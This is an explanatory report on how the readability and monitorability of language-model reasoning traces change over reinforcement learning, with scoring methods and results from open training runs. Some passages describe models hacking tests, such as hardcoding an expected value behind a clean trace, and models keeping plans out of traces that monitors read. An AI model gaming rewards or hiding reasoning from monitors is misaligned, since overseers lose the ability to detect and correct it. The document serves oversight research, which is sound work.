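# How the Readability of AI Reasoning Traces Changes with More Reinforcement Learning

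## What outcome training rewards and how it can change a reasoning trace

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. The trace can run to thousands of words, including false starts and checks, and it mostly reads like ordinary prose because the model first learned to write from human text. Developers turn a general language model into a reasoning model largely through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, receives a numerical reward for each attempt and becomes more likely to produce attempts like the ones that scored well. In outcome-based RL, which many papers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward depends on the final result, such as whether a maths answer matches the known solution or a program passes its tests.

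Safety researchers read reasoning traces to learn what a model is doing, so they want to know whether traces become harder to read with more outcome training and, if so, whether the decline continues, levels off or reverses. There is little evidence, and most of it comes from small models with public weights. Much of it measures proxies for readability.

### One step of training

The common open algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Shao and colleagues introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and by the following year it had become a dominant approach for verifiable rewards, according to *XRPO* (2025). In one step the model receives a question and writes a group of complete outputs, each with a trace and an answer. A checker, often a simple rule, gives each output a reward $r_i$, say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then computes each output's advantage,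 which is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model writes 16 outputs and four are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct output has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the four correct outputs and lowers it for those in the other twelve. A clipping rule limits how far one update can usefully move those probabilities, and a KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from a reference copy of itself.

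Under outcome supervision, as *DeepSeekMath* describes it, every token in an output gets the same advantage. If that advantage is +1.73, it applies equally to the line that solves the problem and to a muddled aside. The advantages in a group of outputs sum to zero, so a phrase that is equally common in right and wrong outputs gets roughly no net push, and its frequency can drift by chance. A private shorthand that helps the model reach right answers becomes more likely with repeated updates, whether or not a person could follow it, because nothing in the formula refers to wording. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to imitate written examples token by token, including their reasoning traces. Process supervision, which *DeepSeekMath* also tests, scores each reasoning step separately.

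The Chinese company DeepSeek used outcome training at large scale to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 outputs per question, for a total of about 5.3 million outputs. The reward gave equal weight to a correct result and to correct format, which required the model to put its reasoning between a pair of tags. The format reward is a small exception to the rule that only the answer counts, but it did not depend on how the reasoning read. DeepSeek reported that the finished model's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single trace.

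Still, a model can keep its wording even if that wording earns no reward. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that pretraining leaves models with a strong tendency to use language much as people do. They add that largely the same weights produce the trace and the answer, so training that makes answers pleasant to read may also affect the trace. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that outcome reward does not limit how far the language can drift, but they expect little drift on familiar tasks. On those tasks, RL can succeed by drawing out what the base model could already do (behaviour sharpening), which creates little pressure to change how the model writes.

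### What drifted text looks like

Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment that METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, found in the internal reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. Without its stray quotation marks, it reads: "Wanted. Ok. But forging above. Ear illusions. Better: We'll. Now final code steps". The last phrase suggests that the model was about to write a program, but the rest is unintelligible. The fragment shows that a deployed frontier model can produce such text, but not how often this happens or how much RL came before it.

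Most drift is milder. Sullivan and Koller cite a sentence in the house style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which in plain English is "Only owners can merge". They also give an example from a small model they trained with outcome rewards on school arithmetic, which confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. Its grammar was still correct, but its words had started to refer to the wrong things.

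In contrast to these examples, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) found average legibility between 97.3% and 99.9% when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the traces of five reasoning models on hard benchmark questions. No trace scored below 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. The grader saw only traces that led to correct answers, which probably raised the scores, and all five models are now more than a year old.

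### Where the term "language drift" comes from

Language drift is the movement of a model's language away from ordinary human usage during training. The term is older than reasoning models and comes from experiments with small agents that had to communicate. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) chained two translation models, one from French to English and one from English to German, and trained the pair only on the quality of the German. On BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation, the German rose from 16.30 to 24.51 while the intermediate English fell from 27.18 to 12.38. In that experiment, adding a reward for plausible English brought the English back up to between 21.63 and 25.05 and improved the German further.

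*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) adopted the term and divided drift into three kinds. In its game, a speaker model describes one of two pictures so that a listener model can pick it out. Structural drift breaks the grammar, as in "it is camping camping". Semantic drift changes what words mean, as when one speaker used "tree" for the ground. Pragmatic drift is the hardest to detect. One speaker produced "Mike has a hat", which was fluent and true of both pictures, yet the listener trained alongside it chose correctly, while a human could only guess. When a speaker learned from reward alone, without first learning English, its partner picked the right picture in 98% of the difficult cases, while human listeners did so in 50%, which is chance.

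Korbak and colleagues cite this work as a reason to expect trouble from outcome rewards. The analogy is loose because the work used small recurrent networks playing simple games. Two of those networks could develop a private code, whereas a reasoning model is the only intended reader of its own trace. Even so, a reasoning trace could also stay fluent while its meaning changes, and a fluency score would miss that.

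### Readability, monitorability and controllability

Published measurements follow three different properties of a trace, and the three can move separately.

Readability, which some papers call legibility, is how well a human or another model can follow the trace as ordinary language. Suppose a model planning a delivery route writes "hub B twice, slack folds, so 41 minus the ghost leg". Outcome training gives it full reward if the answer is right, even though a reader can't tell how the model reached it. Emmons and colleagues grade legibility separately from the quality of the reasoning, so a confused argument in clear English scores well on legibility. They also separate legibility from coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the steps that lead to the answer. A complete proof in a language the reader doesn't know would have full coverage but no legibility.

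Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace can predict a given property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheats on a test. For example, a coding agent that has to make a failing test pass might write in clear English that it will tidy the function and rerun the tests, then submit code that just returns the value the test expects. The trace is readable, but a monitor reading it would miss the cheat. Another agent might write "tst only chks n=3, hardcode, skip rest", which is harder to read but reveals the cheat.

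Trace length also complicates the comparison. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares two related models on monitorability tests that Guan and colleagues released in 2025. In one kind of test, experimenters change the model's input, see whether its behaviour shifts, and check whether a monitor can infer why. The paper cites earlier work that found longer traces are generally easier to monitor. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's outputs grew steadily longer during training. A monitorability score could therefore hold steady or rise during RL because the model writes more, even as each sentence gets worse.

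Controllability is how often a model can change its trace when told to. For example, a model with low controllability that is told to plan a dinner without using the word "oven" in its reasoning may still start with "Okay, preheat the oven". High controllability is a warning sign, since a model that can keep a word out of its trace on request might also be able to keep out a plan that a monitor is looking for. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) tested models on eight such instructions. Average compliance was 7.8% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for OLMo-3.1-32B, but 50% for the much larger GLM-5.2.

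Across twelve models, Van Deventer and colleagues found a mixed link between controllability and monitorability. Skill at leaving things out often went with lower monitorability, while skill at adding or restyling text, such as numbering sentences or writing in Spanish, mostly went with higher monitorability. An average over all eight instructions hides this difference. A trace can also score high on control and low on legibility. A model that reasons in Spanish on request gets full marks for control, but if the question is in English, the rubric of Emmons and colleagues would give the same trace a legibility score of 0.

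### Four possible curves

A plot of readability against the amount of RL is called a dose-response curve, a term from medicine. To draw one, a researcher scores traces from several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive points in training. The invented scores below, on a scale from 0 to 4, show four shapes the curve could take.

| Training steps | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
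|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Plateau | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Decline, then recovery | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Early improvement | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

The first three rows agree up to step 2,000, so a study that stopped there could not choose between them.

A steady decline in readability would fit a model that keeps meeting tasks beyond its starting ability, so that training keeps producing new behaviour, including new ways of writing. A plateau could mean that the language has settled, for instance because the KL penalty balances the pull of the reward, or that the model has stopped learning. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) describes how learning stagnates when all the outputs to a question earn the same reward, because their advantages fall to zero. Further steps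 then barely change the model, so a plateau in such a run is a poor guide to how harder tasks would change the wording.

A recovery in readability is harder to explain by the outcome reward alone, because that reward doesn't directly favor clear text. Garbled writing would have to start making correct answers less likely. Otherwise, someone has probably intervened, for example by adding a language-consistency reward, which is an extra reward for keeping the trace in the language of the question. The recovery would then be an effect of that intervention, not of more outcome training.

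Whether readability improves early in RL depends on the starting model. Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models that had only been pretrained. Before RL, these models answered the question and then kept inventing and answering new ones until they hit the length limit. RL can teach such a model to stop after its answer, and a judge who reads the whole output would probably find that clearer. A model that already gives clean answers has less to gain in this way, so its readability may fall from the start of RL.

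The shape of the change in readability matters to people who use traces to catch misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues describe monitors, automated systems that read a model's trace and flag suspicious passages for blocking or review. Monitors work partly because models have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task, and partly because hard problems force a model to use its trace as working memory. Sullivan and Koller connect the loss of readable traces to recent security incidents with AI agents, including the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

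Korbak and colleagues suggest that if monitorability degrades during training, a developer might prefer to use an earlier checkpoint. How well this works depends on how readability changes over training. If readability declines steadily, more training means less oversight, and going back to an earlier checkpoint restores oversight but loses capability. If readability falls and then levels off, a developer can test the monitors at that lower level and, if they still work, keep training without losing more oversight. A developer who expects readability to recover might keep training through the decline, which would be a bad mistake if it continued to fall. If readability improves early in training, the earliest checkpoint may be the least readable.

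## Choosing a unit of training and a readability score

Whether readability appears to decline steadily or level off during a run depends partly on the units of the plot. Most papers plot results against training steps, but 2,000 steps in one run can involve twenty times as many generated tokens as 2,000 steps in another. Researchers also use several different scores, some of which only partly measure readability.

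### Units for the amount of training

Optimiser steps, each of which is one update of the model's weights, are the most common unit because training software logs them automatically. A step count doesn't show how many outputs went into each update, how long they were or how far the update moved the weights. That distance depends heavily on the learning rate, which Sullivan and Koller varied fifty-fold, from 0.000001 to 0.00005, while tuning their small runs.

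"Step" can also mean either a rollout step (one round of writing outputs) or an optimiser step (one weight update). *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an open RL system in which a 32-billion-parameter (32B) model writes 8,192 outputs and is then updated 16 times, each time on 512 of those outputs. Each rollout step in that system therefore includes 16 optimiser steps.

A count of problems seen doesn't show how many attempts the model made at each problem or how often problems were repeated. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained models on 128 problems per step for 800 steps. Their maths run had only 5,000 problems, so the model saw each one about 20 times. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, also used 128 problems per step, but from a set of about 129,000, and the main phase of their 32B run went through the set roughly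 once.

Tokens generated are a better measure of how much text the reward could have shaped. This unit doesn't account for model size, even though a token from a 32B model takes about 20 times as much computation as one from a 1.5B model. Some tokens also have no effect on the weights. The DAPO system, for example, discards every question that the model gets right on all attempts or wrong on all attempts, but the tokens in those attempts still count towards the total.

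GPU-hours measure cost, which makes them useful for budgeting, but they vary with the hardware and how well the software uses it. Yu and colleagues note that when every GPU must finish generating outputs before an update can start, a few very long outputs take up most of the time. Hu and colleagues train a second network, called a critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. They update the critic 12 times for each update of the model that writes the traces, and those updates add to the GPU-hours.

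Share of total training compute is the RL compute divided by all the compute used to train the model, including pretraining. It shows how much of a developer's effort goes into RL, but 1% of a very large training run can be more RL than 50% of a small one. It also leaves out RL done on another model whose outputs were used as training data. The 1.5B model in Xiong and colleagues' study had already learned to reason by imitating traces from DeepSeek-R1, so some effects of DeepSeek's RL may have been present before step 0. The zero point of every other unit has the same problem.

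The last candidate is distance from the starting model. Sullivan and Koller mention a measure that other researchers use for how much a model has forgotten:

$$D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the checkpoint and $x$ is a question. To estimate the divergence, a researcher samples outputs from the starting model and averages the log of the starting model's probability for each output divided by the checkpoint's. If the starting model gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the checkpoint gives it 0.4, that token adds $\ln(0.5/0.4) \approx 0.22$. Longer outputs tend to have larger totals, so it makes sense to divide by the number of tokens.

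Distance can reveal a stalled run, in which steps and tokens accumulate while the weights barely move. But it doesn't distinguish between kinds of change. A base model that learns to stop after its answer can move far from its starting point without changing its wording. Any change in wording also increases the distance, so a plot of readability against distance partly compares the wording with itself.

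The number of tokens generated is probably the best default unit of training, with distance as a second axis. Whichever unit a study plots, it should report questions per step, outputs per question, average output length and updates per round, so that others can convert to other units.

### What 2,000 steps can mean

The training settings in Xiong and colleagues and in DAPO show how large the conversion between units can be. The arithmetic assumes that the average output in each study is a quarter of the maximum length, and that Xiong and colleagues' batch of 128 means 128 questions.

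| | Xiong and colleagues | Yu and colleagues (DAPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per round of writing | 128 | 512 |
| Outputs per question | 16 | 16 |
| Outputs per round | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Maximum output length (tokens) | 4,096 | 20,480 |
| Assumed average length (tokens) | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Tokens per round | 2.1 million | 42 million |
| Tokens in 2,000 rounds | 4.2 billion | 84 billion |

The second run generates 20 times as many tokens. But if the DAPO figure of 2,000 counts weight updates, the model has been through only 125 rounds and generated about 5.2 billion tokens. At the same step count, the second run has therefore generated either 20 or 1.25 times as many tokens as the first, depending on what "step" means.

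The choice of unit can also change the shape of a curve within a single run, because outputs often get longer during training. If the average length rises evenly from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, the second half of the steps produces two thirds of the tokens. A readability score that falls in a straight line when plotted against steps would then flatten out when plotted against tokens, and a reader might mistake this for the start of a plateau.

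### How large the published runs are

The table below estimates the total outputs for several runs by multiplying steps, questions per step and outputs per question. For Sullivan and Koller, the estimate uses the size of their dataset, GSM8K, which has about 7,500 training problems in school arithmetic.

| Run | Model size | Steps | Outputs per step | Total outputs | Score for the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
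| Sullivan and Koller | 1B to 1.5B | 1 or 2 passes through the dataset | 64 or 128 per problem | 0.5 to 1.9 million | Guessing the answer from part of the trace |
| Xiong and colleagues | 1.5B and 4B | 800 | 2,048 | 1.6 million | Monitorability |
| Hu and colleagues | 32B | 1,200 | 8,192 | 9.8 million | None |
| Yu and colleagues (DAPO) | 32B | No total in the text | 8,192 per round | Unknown | None |
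| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 671B | 10,400 | 512 | 5.3 million | None, only a remark that the output was hard to read |

Hu and colleagues trained the same 32B base model as DeepSeek in a tenth as many steps, and they present their run as efficient for that reason. But each of their steps used 8,192 outputs, while DeepSeek's largest run used 512 per step. If DeepSeek's 32B run also used 512, Hu and colleagues' model wrote more outputs in total.

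In this table, only Sullivan and Koller's runs have a score for how well a reader can follow the trace. Those runs stopped each output at 256 tokens, so the largest generated at most about 0.5 billion tokens. If Hu and colleagues' outputs averaged 1,000 tokens, their run generated about 20 times as many, with a model that needs about 20 times as much computation per token. Generating them would have taken roughly 400 times as much computation, and this comparison is only with an open run from 2025.

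The gap to frontier runs is larger, but these sources don't give enough information to calculate it. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, plots monitorability against RL steps for two of OpenAI's frontier training runs, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, but its discussion of the runs gives no token or compute figure. A later plot from the same group covers a frontier run that continues past step 600, which by step count alone looks similar to the 800-step run of a 1.5B model. Yu and colleagues complained in 2025 that developers were concealing key details of how they trained their leading reasoning models, so any outside estimate is rough.

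Some evidence about monitorability comes from frontier-scale runs, but the readability scores in these studies come from runs at least hundreds of times smaller.

### Four scores for the trace

The most direct score is a rating from a judge model. A researcher gives the judge a trace and a rubric covering qualities such as grammar, ordinary word choice and ease of understanding, and asks for a number from 0 to 100. This is cheap and close to what most people mean by readability. The score depends on what the rubric counts as a fault, however. Many rubrics penalise text that isn't in English, but Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people switch languages too, so it is unclear how much of a model's language mixing is real drift. A strong judge may also understand text that a human reader could not.

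Sullivan and Koller instead test whether other models can predict the answer from part of the trace. They cut each trace at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and have three small models (0.5B to 1B) predict the final answer at each point. For example, if the trace is "3 boxes of 12 eggs make 36. Five break, so 36 − 5 = 31", a reader given everything up to "Five break" has a good chance of predicting 31. The readers aren't given the question, so they have to rely on the trace. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the answer of the model that wrote the trace, even if that answer is wrong. Averaging over three readers reduces the effect of any one reader's quirks. A clear trace will still score badly at most cut points if its decisive step comes in the last line, and a reader that is weak at arithmetic will lower the score of a clear trace.

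OpenAI's monitorability score is the true positive rate times the true negative rate. If a monitor catches 80 of 100 cheating attempts and clears 90 of 100 honest ones, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that guesses at random gets 0.25. Guan and colleagues chose this score over F1, a common accuracy measure, because F1 changes with how often the model cheats. If 100 out of 10,000 attempts are cheating, a monitor that is right 99% of the time on both cheating and honest attempts catches 99 of the 100 and raises 99 false alarms, so its F1 is about 0.66. Its monitorability score is 0.98 however often the model cheats. This matters for a curve over training because the rate of cheating can differ between checkpoints.

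The tests that change the model's input, for instance by adding a hint, need an adjustment because the model would sometimes have picked the hinted answer anyway. If it picks that answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it, the hint must account for at least 0.60/0.85, or about 71%, of the hinted runs where it picks that answer. A monitor that flags at least 71% of those runs gets the maximum true-positive score.

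The fourth score, controllability, is the share of traces that comply with an instruction about the trace itself.

### Why the scores need separate axes

If all four scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and drawn on one plot, a drop of 0.1 would mean something different on each line. A random monitor gets a monitorability score of 0.25, whereas a judge's rating of 25 out of 100 has no such baseline. For controllability, the warning sign is a rise rather than a drop.

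The scores can also move in opposite directions, because a trace in clear English may leave out a cheat that a garbled one would reveal. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, divide monitoring failures into cases where the relevant information is missing from the trace and cases where it is there but the monitor can't read it. The score alone doesn't show which happened.

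Even scores with the same name may not be comparable. Xiong and colleagues use OpenAI's formula, but their main monitor is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, while Guan and colleagues mostly use GPT-5 Thinking. Xiong and colleagues treat monitorability as a property of the model under study, independent of the monitor, whereas Guan and colleagues define it as depending on both. The second definition seems right for comparing numbers across papers, since a weak monitor will miss things that a strong one would catch. It is safest to plot each score in a separate panel, with the same horizontal axis for all of them.

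### A minimal protocol

A study that follows these steps could distinguish between the possible curves, at least for its own model and tasks.

1. Choose questions that the model will not train on, and use the same ones at every checkpoint. Include some that the starting model usually gets wrong. Score the traces that lead to wrong answers as well, but report them separately.

2. Save a checkpoint before RL starts and at least five or six during training, spaced by tokens generated. Add extra ones early, since Xiong and colleagues saw most of the movement in their scores within the first 300 steps. To compare two training methods, also pick checkpoints with similar accuracy, as Sullivan and Koller did, so that a difference in skill doesn't pass for a difference in wording.

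3. Repeat the run with several random seeds, which control things like the sampling of outputs. Sullivan and Koller used five per configuration. Plot each seed separately, because an average can hide one run that went badly wrong.

4. Keep the sampling settings the same throughout. Temperature, which controls how much chance goes into the choice of each token, matters most, because a high temperature produces more odd words from the same model. Xiong and colleagues trained at 1.0 and tested at 0.6, while Sullivan and Koller removed chance from their tests altogether. Either choice works within a study, but it makes the two studies' numbers harder to compare.

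5. Use one version of the judge with one prompt, and score all the checkpoints together at the end in random order. The judge should not see which checkpoint a trace came from.

6. Decide in advance when a score is too noisy to report. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model has a reason to give wrong answers on purpose, and monitorability appeared to drop late in a frontier run. Guan and colleagues later found that the hint had almost stopped affecting the model by then, so the score mostly reflected chance. They now sample 30 outputs with the hint and 30 without, use 60% of them to check that the hint has a real effect, and calculate the score from the rest. If fewer than 10% of the questions pass the check, they report nothing. Under that rule, the points from about step 600 onwards disappeared, and the apparent drop went with them.

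7. Have people read some of the traces from every checkpoint, including a random sample and the ones with the lowest scores. Twenty or thirty per checkpoint is enough to notice if the judge is penalising something harmless or missing text that no person can follow. In OpenAI's case, reading samples from before and after the drop also pointed to noise, since many of the late wrong answers were not the ones that the prompt had suggested.

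## What open training runs show from checkpoint to checkpoint

None of the public runs below follows that whole protocol. Most of the researchers measured something other than readability, such as the number of language switches, whether the trace held enough information to reach the answer, or monitorability and controllability. A small mentorship project came closest to producing a readability curve. Sullivan and Koller tested how well readers could follow their models, but only at one or two selected checkpoints per run, so their results are more useful for understanding what causes drift than how it progresses during training.

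### Nonsense tokens at high temperature

In autumn 2025, participants in SPAR, a research mentorship programme, tried to produce a small model whose reasoning was unreadable but still useful, so that others could study it. They started from two models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They trained these models further with GRPO on maths problems, typically with 128 questions per step and five outputs per question. To save compute, they trained only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA. xAI's Grok 4 Fast rated the traces for readability from 0 to 100, using a rubric that also counted non-English text and unsuitable length as faults.

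The setting that mattered most was the sampling temperature during training. At temperature $T$, a token with probability $p_i$ gets the new probability

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model gives the right next word a probability of 0.95 and spreads the other 0.05 evenly over 500 unsuitable tokens. At a temperature of 1.0 it picks an unsuitable token 5% of the time, at 1.3 about 30%, and at 1.5 about 53%. The effect is usually smaller in real models, which are often much surer of the next word. Training at 1.5 therefore produces many outputs with stray tokens, and some of those still reach the right answer and earn the reward.

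On GSM8K, the school arithmetic dataset, the SPAR group combined a temperature of 1.5 with an entropy bonus of 0.005, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens. In several runs, accuracy held steady or rose while nonsense tokens accumulated. With the temperature at 1.3, or without the bonus, the traces contained little or no nonsense. One published example of garbled output comes from step 188 of 234. At the group's usual settings, 234 steps is about 150,000 outputs. That is less than a third of the smallest run by Sullivan and Koller, so the drift took very little training once the temperature was high enough.

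Some of the stray tokens, such as "Schedulers", "Illuminate" and a Chinese phrase for "does not mean", appeared in several runs with different random seeds, which suggests that the starting model was already prone to producing them. The nonsense mostly appeared between passages of correct, ordinary reasoning, and occasionally replaced a name or a phrase introducing a step. The group concluded that the model had learned to ignore it. That is probably right, but they based it on reading the traces. A stronger test, which the group suggested but didn't run, would train fresh models on the outputs with and without the nonsense and compare their accuracy.

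The group also trained the 1.5B model on about 64,000 problems from Big-Math, a larger and harder collection that allowed longer training without repeating questions. At 128 questions per step, the run lasted 500 steps and produced about 320,000 outputs. One model trained at a temperature of 1.5, this time with no entropy bonus, and a control trained at 1.0. Both were scored on traces sampled at 1.0. Even at that temperature, the model trained at 1.5 eventually used some nonsense, mostly in place of filler words, and still answered correctly. This means that training had changed the weights, because nonsense caused only by noisy sampling would have disappeared at 1.0.

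It is unclear why the bonus seemed necessary on GSM8K but not on Big-Math, or why, when the answer was wrong, the control's traces were less readable than those of the model trained at a temperature of 1.5. The group guesses that the model trained at 1.5 first concentrated its probabilities to cope with the noise, which made its output look cleaner at a temperature of 1.0, and only later came to tolerate nonsense. If so, its readability would rise early and then decline, but this is speculative because there was only one model per temperature.

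Besides experimenting with the KL penalty, the group tried to force compressed reasoning with token budgets. The 7B model lost a little reward for each token by which its output missed a target length. After 8,000 training examples with a mix of 10-token and 500-token targets, outputs for the 10-token target had fallen to about 270 tokens, with 86.5% accuracy compared with 88.8% for the 500-token target. After about 30,000 examples with a 50-token target on every problem, the model mostly stopped calculating and just hit the length exactly. In a gentler version, where the target shrank during training, accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, but the traces stayed generally legible. The model gave up reasoning without first developing a shorthand. In a separate run of about 4,000 steps, researchers rewarded a model for unreadable traces and found none that were also useful.

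The SPAR runs suggest that readability declines gradually over training at a temperature of 1.5 and stays nearly flat at ordinary settings. The runs are too short to show whether readability would later level off or recover. High temperatures also damaged the final answers, so this kind of decline isn't specific to reasoning traces.

### Language mixing in a similar model

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) follows a second series of checkpoints, from Tina-Open-RS1, an open model trained from the same 1.5B model, also using GRPO with LoRA. At each checkpoint, the model answered English maths problems that it hadn't trained on. Language mixing rose from 25.0% to 100% over the course of RL.

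The paper also proposes a mechanism. Among outputs for the same question, those that switched language earned more reward on average than those that stayed in one language. Suppose that 8 of 16 outputs switch language, and that 6 of those 8 are correct, compared with 4 of the other 8. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so the average advantage is about +0.26 for the outputs that switch and −0.26 for the others. GRPO then makes switching more likely at every step.

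Language switching went together with correct answers, but that doesn't show that it caused them. Longer outputs have more chances to contain a switch, and they may also be right more often. A comparison that deleted or translated the switched passages would be more informative.

The 100% figure probably counts outputs that contain at least one language switch, in which case a trace with one Chinese word counts the same as one that is half Chinese. The curve would also have to flatten once every output contains a switch, even if the amount of Chinese in each output keeps growing.

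The difference in scoring may explain why the SPAR group saw so little at a temperature of 1.0 with the same starting model. A single foreign word in a thousand would change Tina-Open-RS1's measure for a trace from no to yes, while a judge might deduct a point or two out of 100. The two runs also used different training data, and probably different amounts of it. I don't think they contradict each other, but quoting only one would give the wrong impression of what ordinary RL does to this model.

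### Traces that stop carrying the answer

A trace can stay in good English and still become useless to a reader. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can check. Each task had 20,000 training problems, and the model produced eight outputs per problem, which makes about 160,000 outputs per task if it saw each problem once. They scored the traces with two new measures.

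Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's own answer depends on its trace. The researchers cut the trace after token $k$, make the model answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ that it gives to its original answer. They compare this with $p_T$, the probability after the full trace:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(p_k, p_T\big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the trace, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 before it writes anything and the probability stays there, every term is zero and so is the CIR. If the probability is 0.1 for the first 80% of the trace and 0.9 after that, the CIR is about 0.29. The maximum is about 0.69, and both figures use natural logarithms.

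Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) is closer to readability. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and ask a second model, GPT-4o mini, to work out the answer, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. A trace that is hard to understand without the question therefore tends to score lower.

Over the whole of training, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. Which tasks declined depended partly on their starting scores, which had a rank correlation with final scores of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. SR declined on 63% of the tasks with smaller improvements. On the hardest problems in a standard maths benchmark, by contrast, accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.56, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

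Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues think the model doesn't need its trace on many of these puzzles. To test this, they trained a second set of models to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both CIR and SR ended below 0.15, these models did about as well as the ones that reasoned, with accuracy 0.053 higher on average. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned were ahead by 0.18. This supports the explanation, because a trace that doesn't help the model earn reward is under no pressure to contain anything. When they trained a different model, Llama 3.2-3B, on the same tasks, its trace on the logic puzzle futoshiki had shrunk by the end of training to the words "reasoning process here", copied from its instructions.

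Those three words are readable, which is the main reason not to treat a fall in SR as a fall in readability. A clear trace also scores badly if it refers to "the matrix above" without copying it out, because the second model isn't given the matrix. Deleting the answer can also damage a good trace. If the answer is 5, the deletion removes every matching 5, including those in the intermediate sums.

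Most of these comparisons use only the start and end of training, but Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues followed eight tasks throughout. Without any help, average CIR on these tasks dropped quickly from about 0.1 to about 0.05, and SR from about 0.2 to below 0.1, and both then stayed low. This is weak evidence of a decline followed by a plateau. They picked these eight tasks because their scores had ended close to zero in the earlier runs, which made a decline likely. After the drop, the scores also had almost no room to fall further.

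SR fell when RL began from the original model, but rose when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on a small number of worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini, training it on the traces but not on the answers. SR reached about 0.65 with 64 solutions and about 0.75 with 512. Accuracy also ended higher, at roughly 0.5 to 0.63 in the runs with more solutions, compared with about 0.3 without any. The tasks and outcome reward were the same with and without fine-tuning, so any claim about how RL changes traces has to specify which model the RL began with.

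Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues also added CIR or SR to the reward. Both scores rose and accuracy stayed about the same, but the wording of the traces was less varied than after fine-tuning on worked solutions.

### Early gains in monitorability

Xiong and colleagues come closest to a full checkpoint series, but for monitorability. They trained the same R1-distilled 1.5B model and Qwen3-4B for 800 steps on different kinds of data and then tested whether a monitor could tell from the trace when a planted hint had changed the answer. They split the gains into two phases. The early gain is the best score in the first 300 steps minus the score before RL, and the late gain is any further improvement over that early peak. The averages over the two models were:

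| Training data | Early gain (steps 0–300) | Late gain (steps 300–800) |
|---|---|---|
| All domains | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following only | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths only | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Monitorability usually rose quickly, then stagnated or declined slightly. It improved with mixed domains and with the addition of instruction-following data, which consists of requests with checkable conditions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. Training on science alone made Qwen3-4B slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less monitorable on code.

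Some of that pattern comes from the definitions. The early gain compares the highest of several scores with a single starting score, so random error pushes it up. If true monitorability never changed, each score had a random error of about 0.03, and the early phase had six checkpoints, the early gain would still average about 0.04, and the late gain would be close to zero. Most of the gains in the table are large enough that I expect a real early rise, but the 0.06 for science could be mostly noise.

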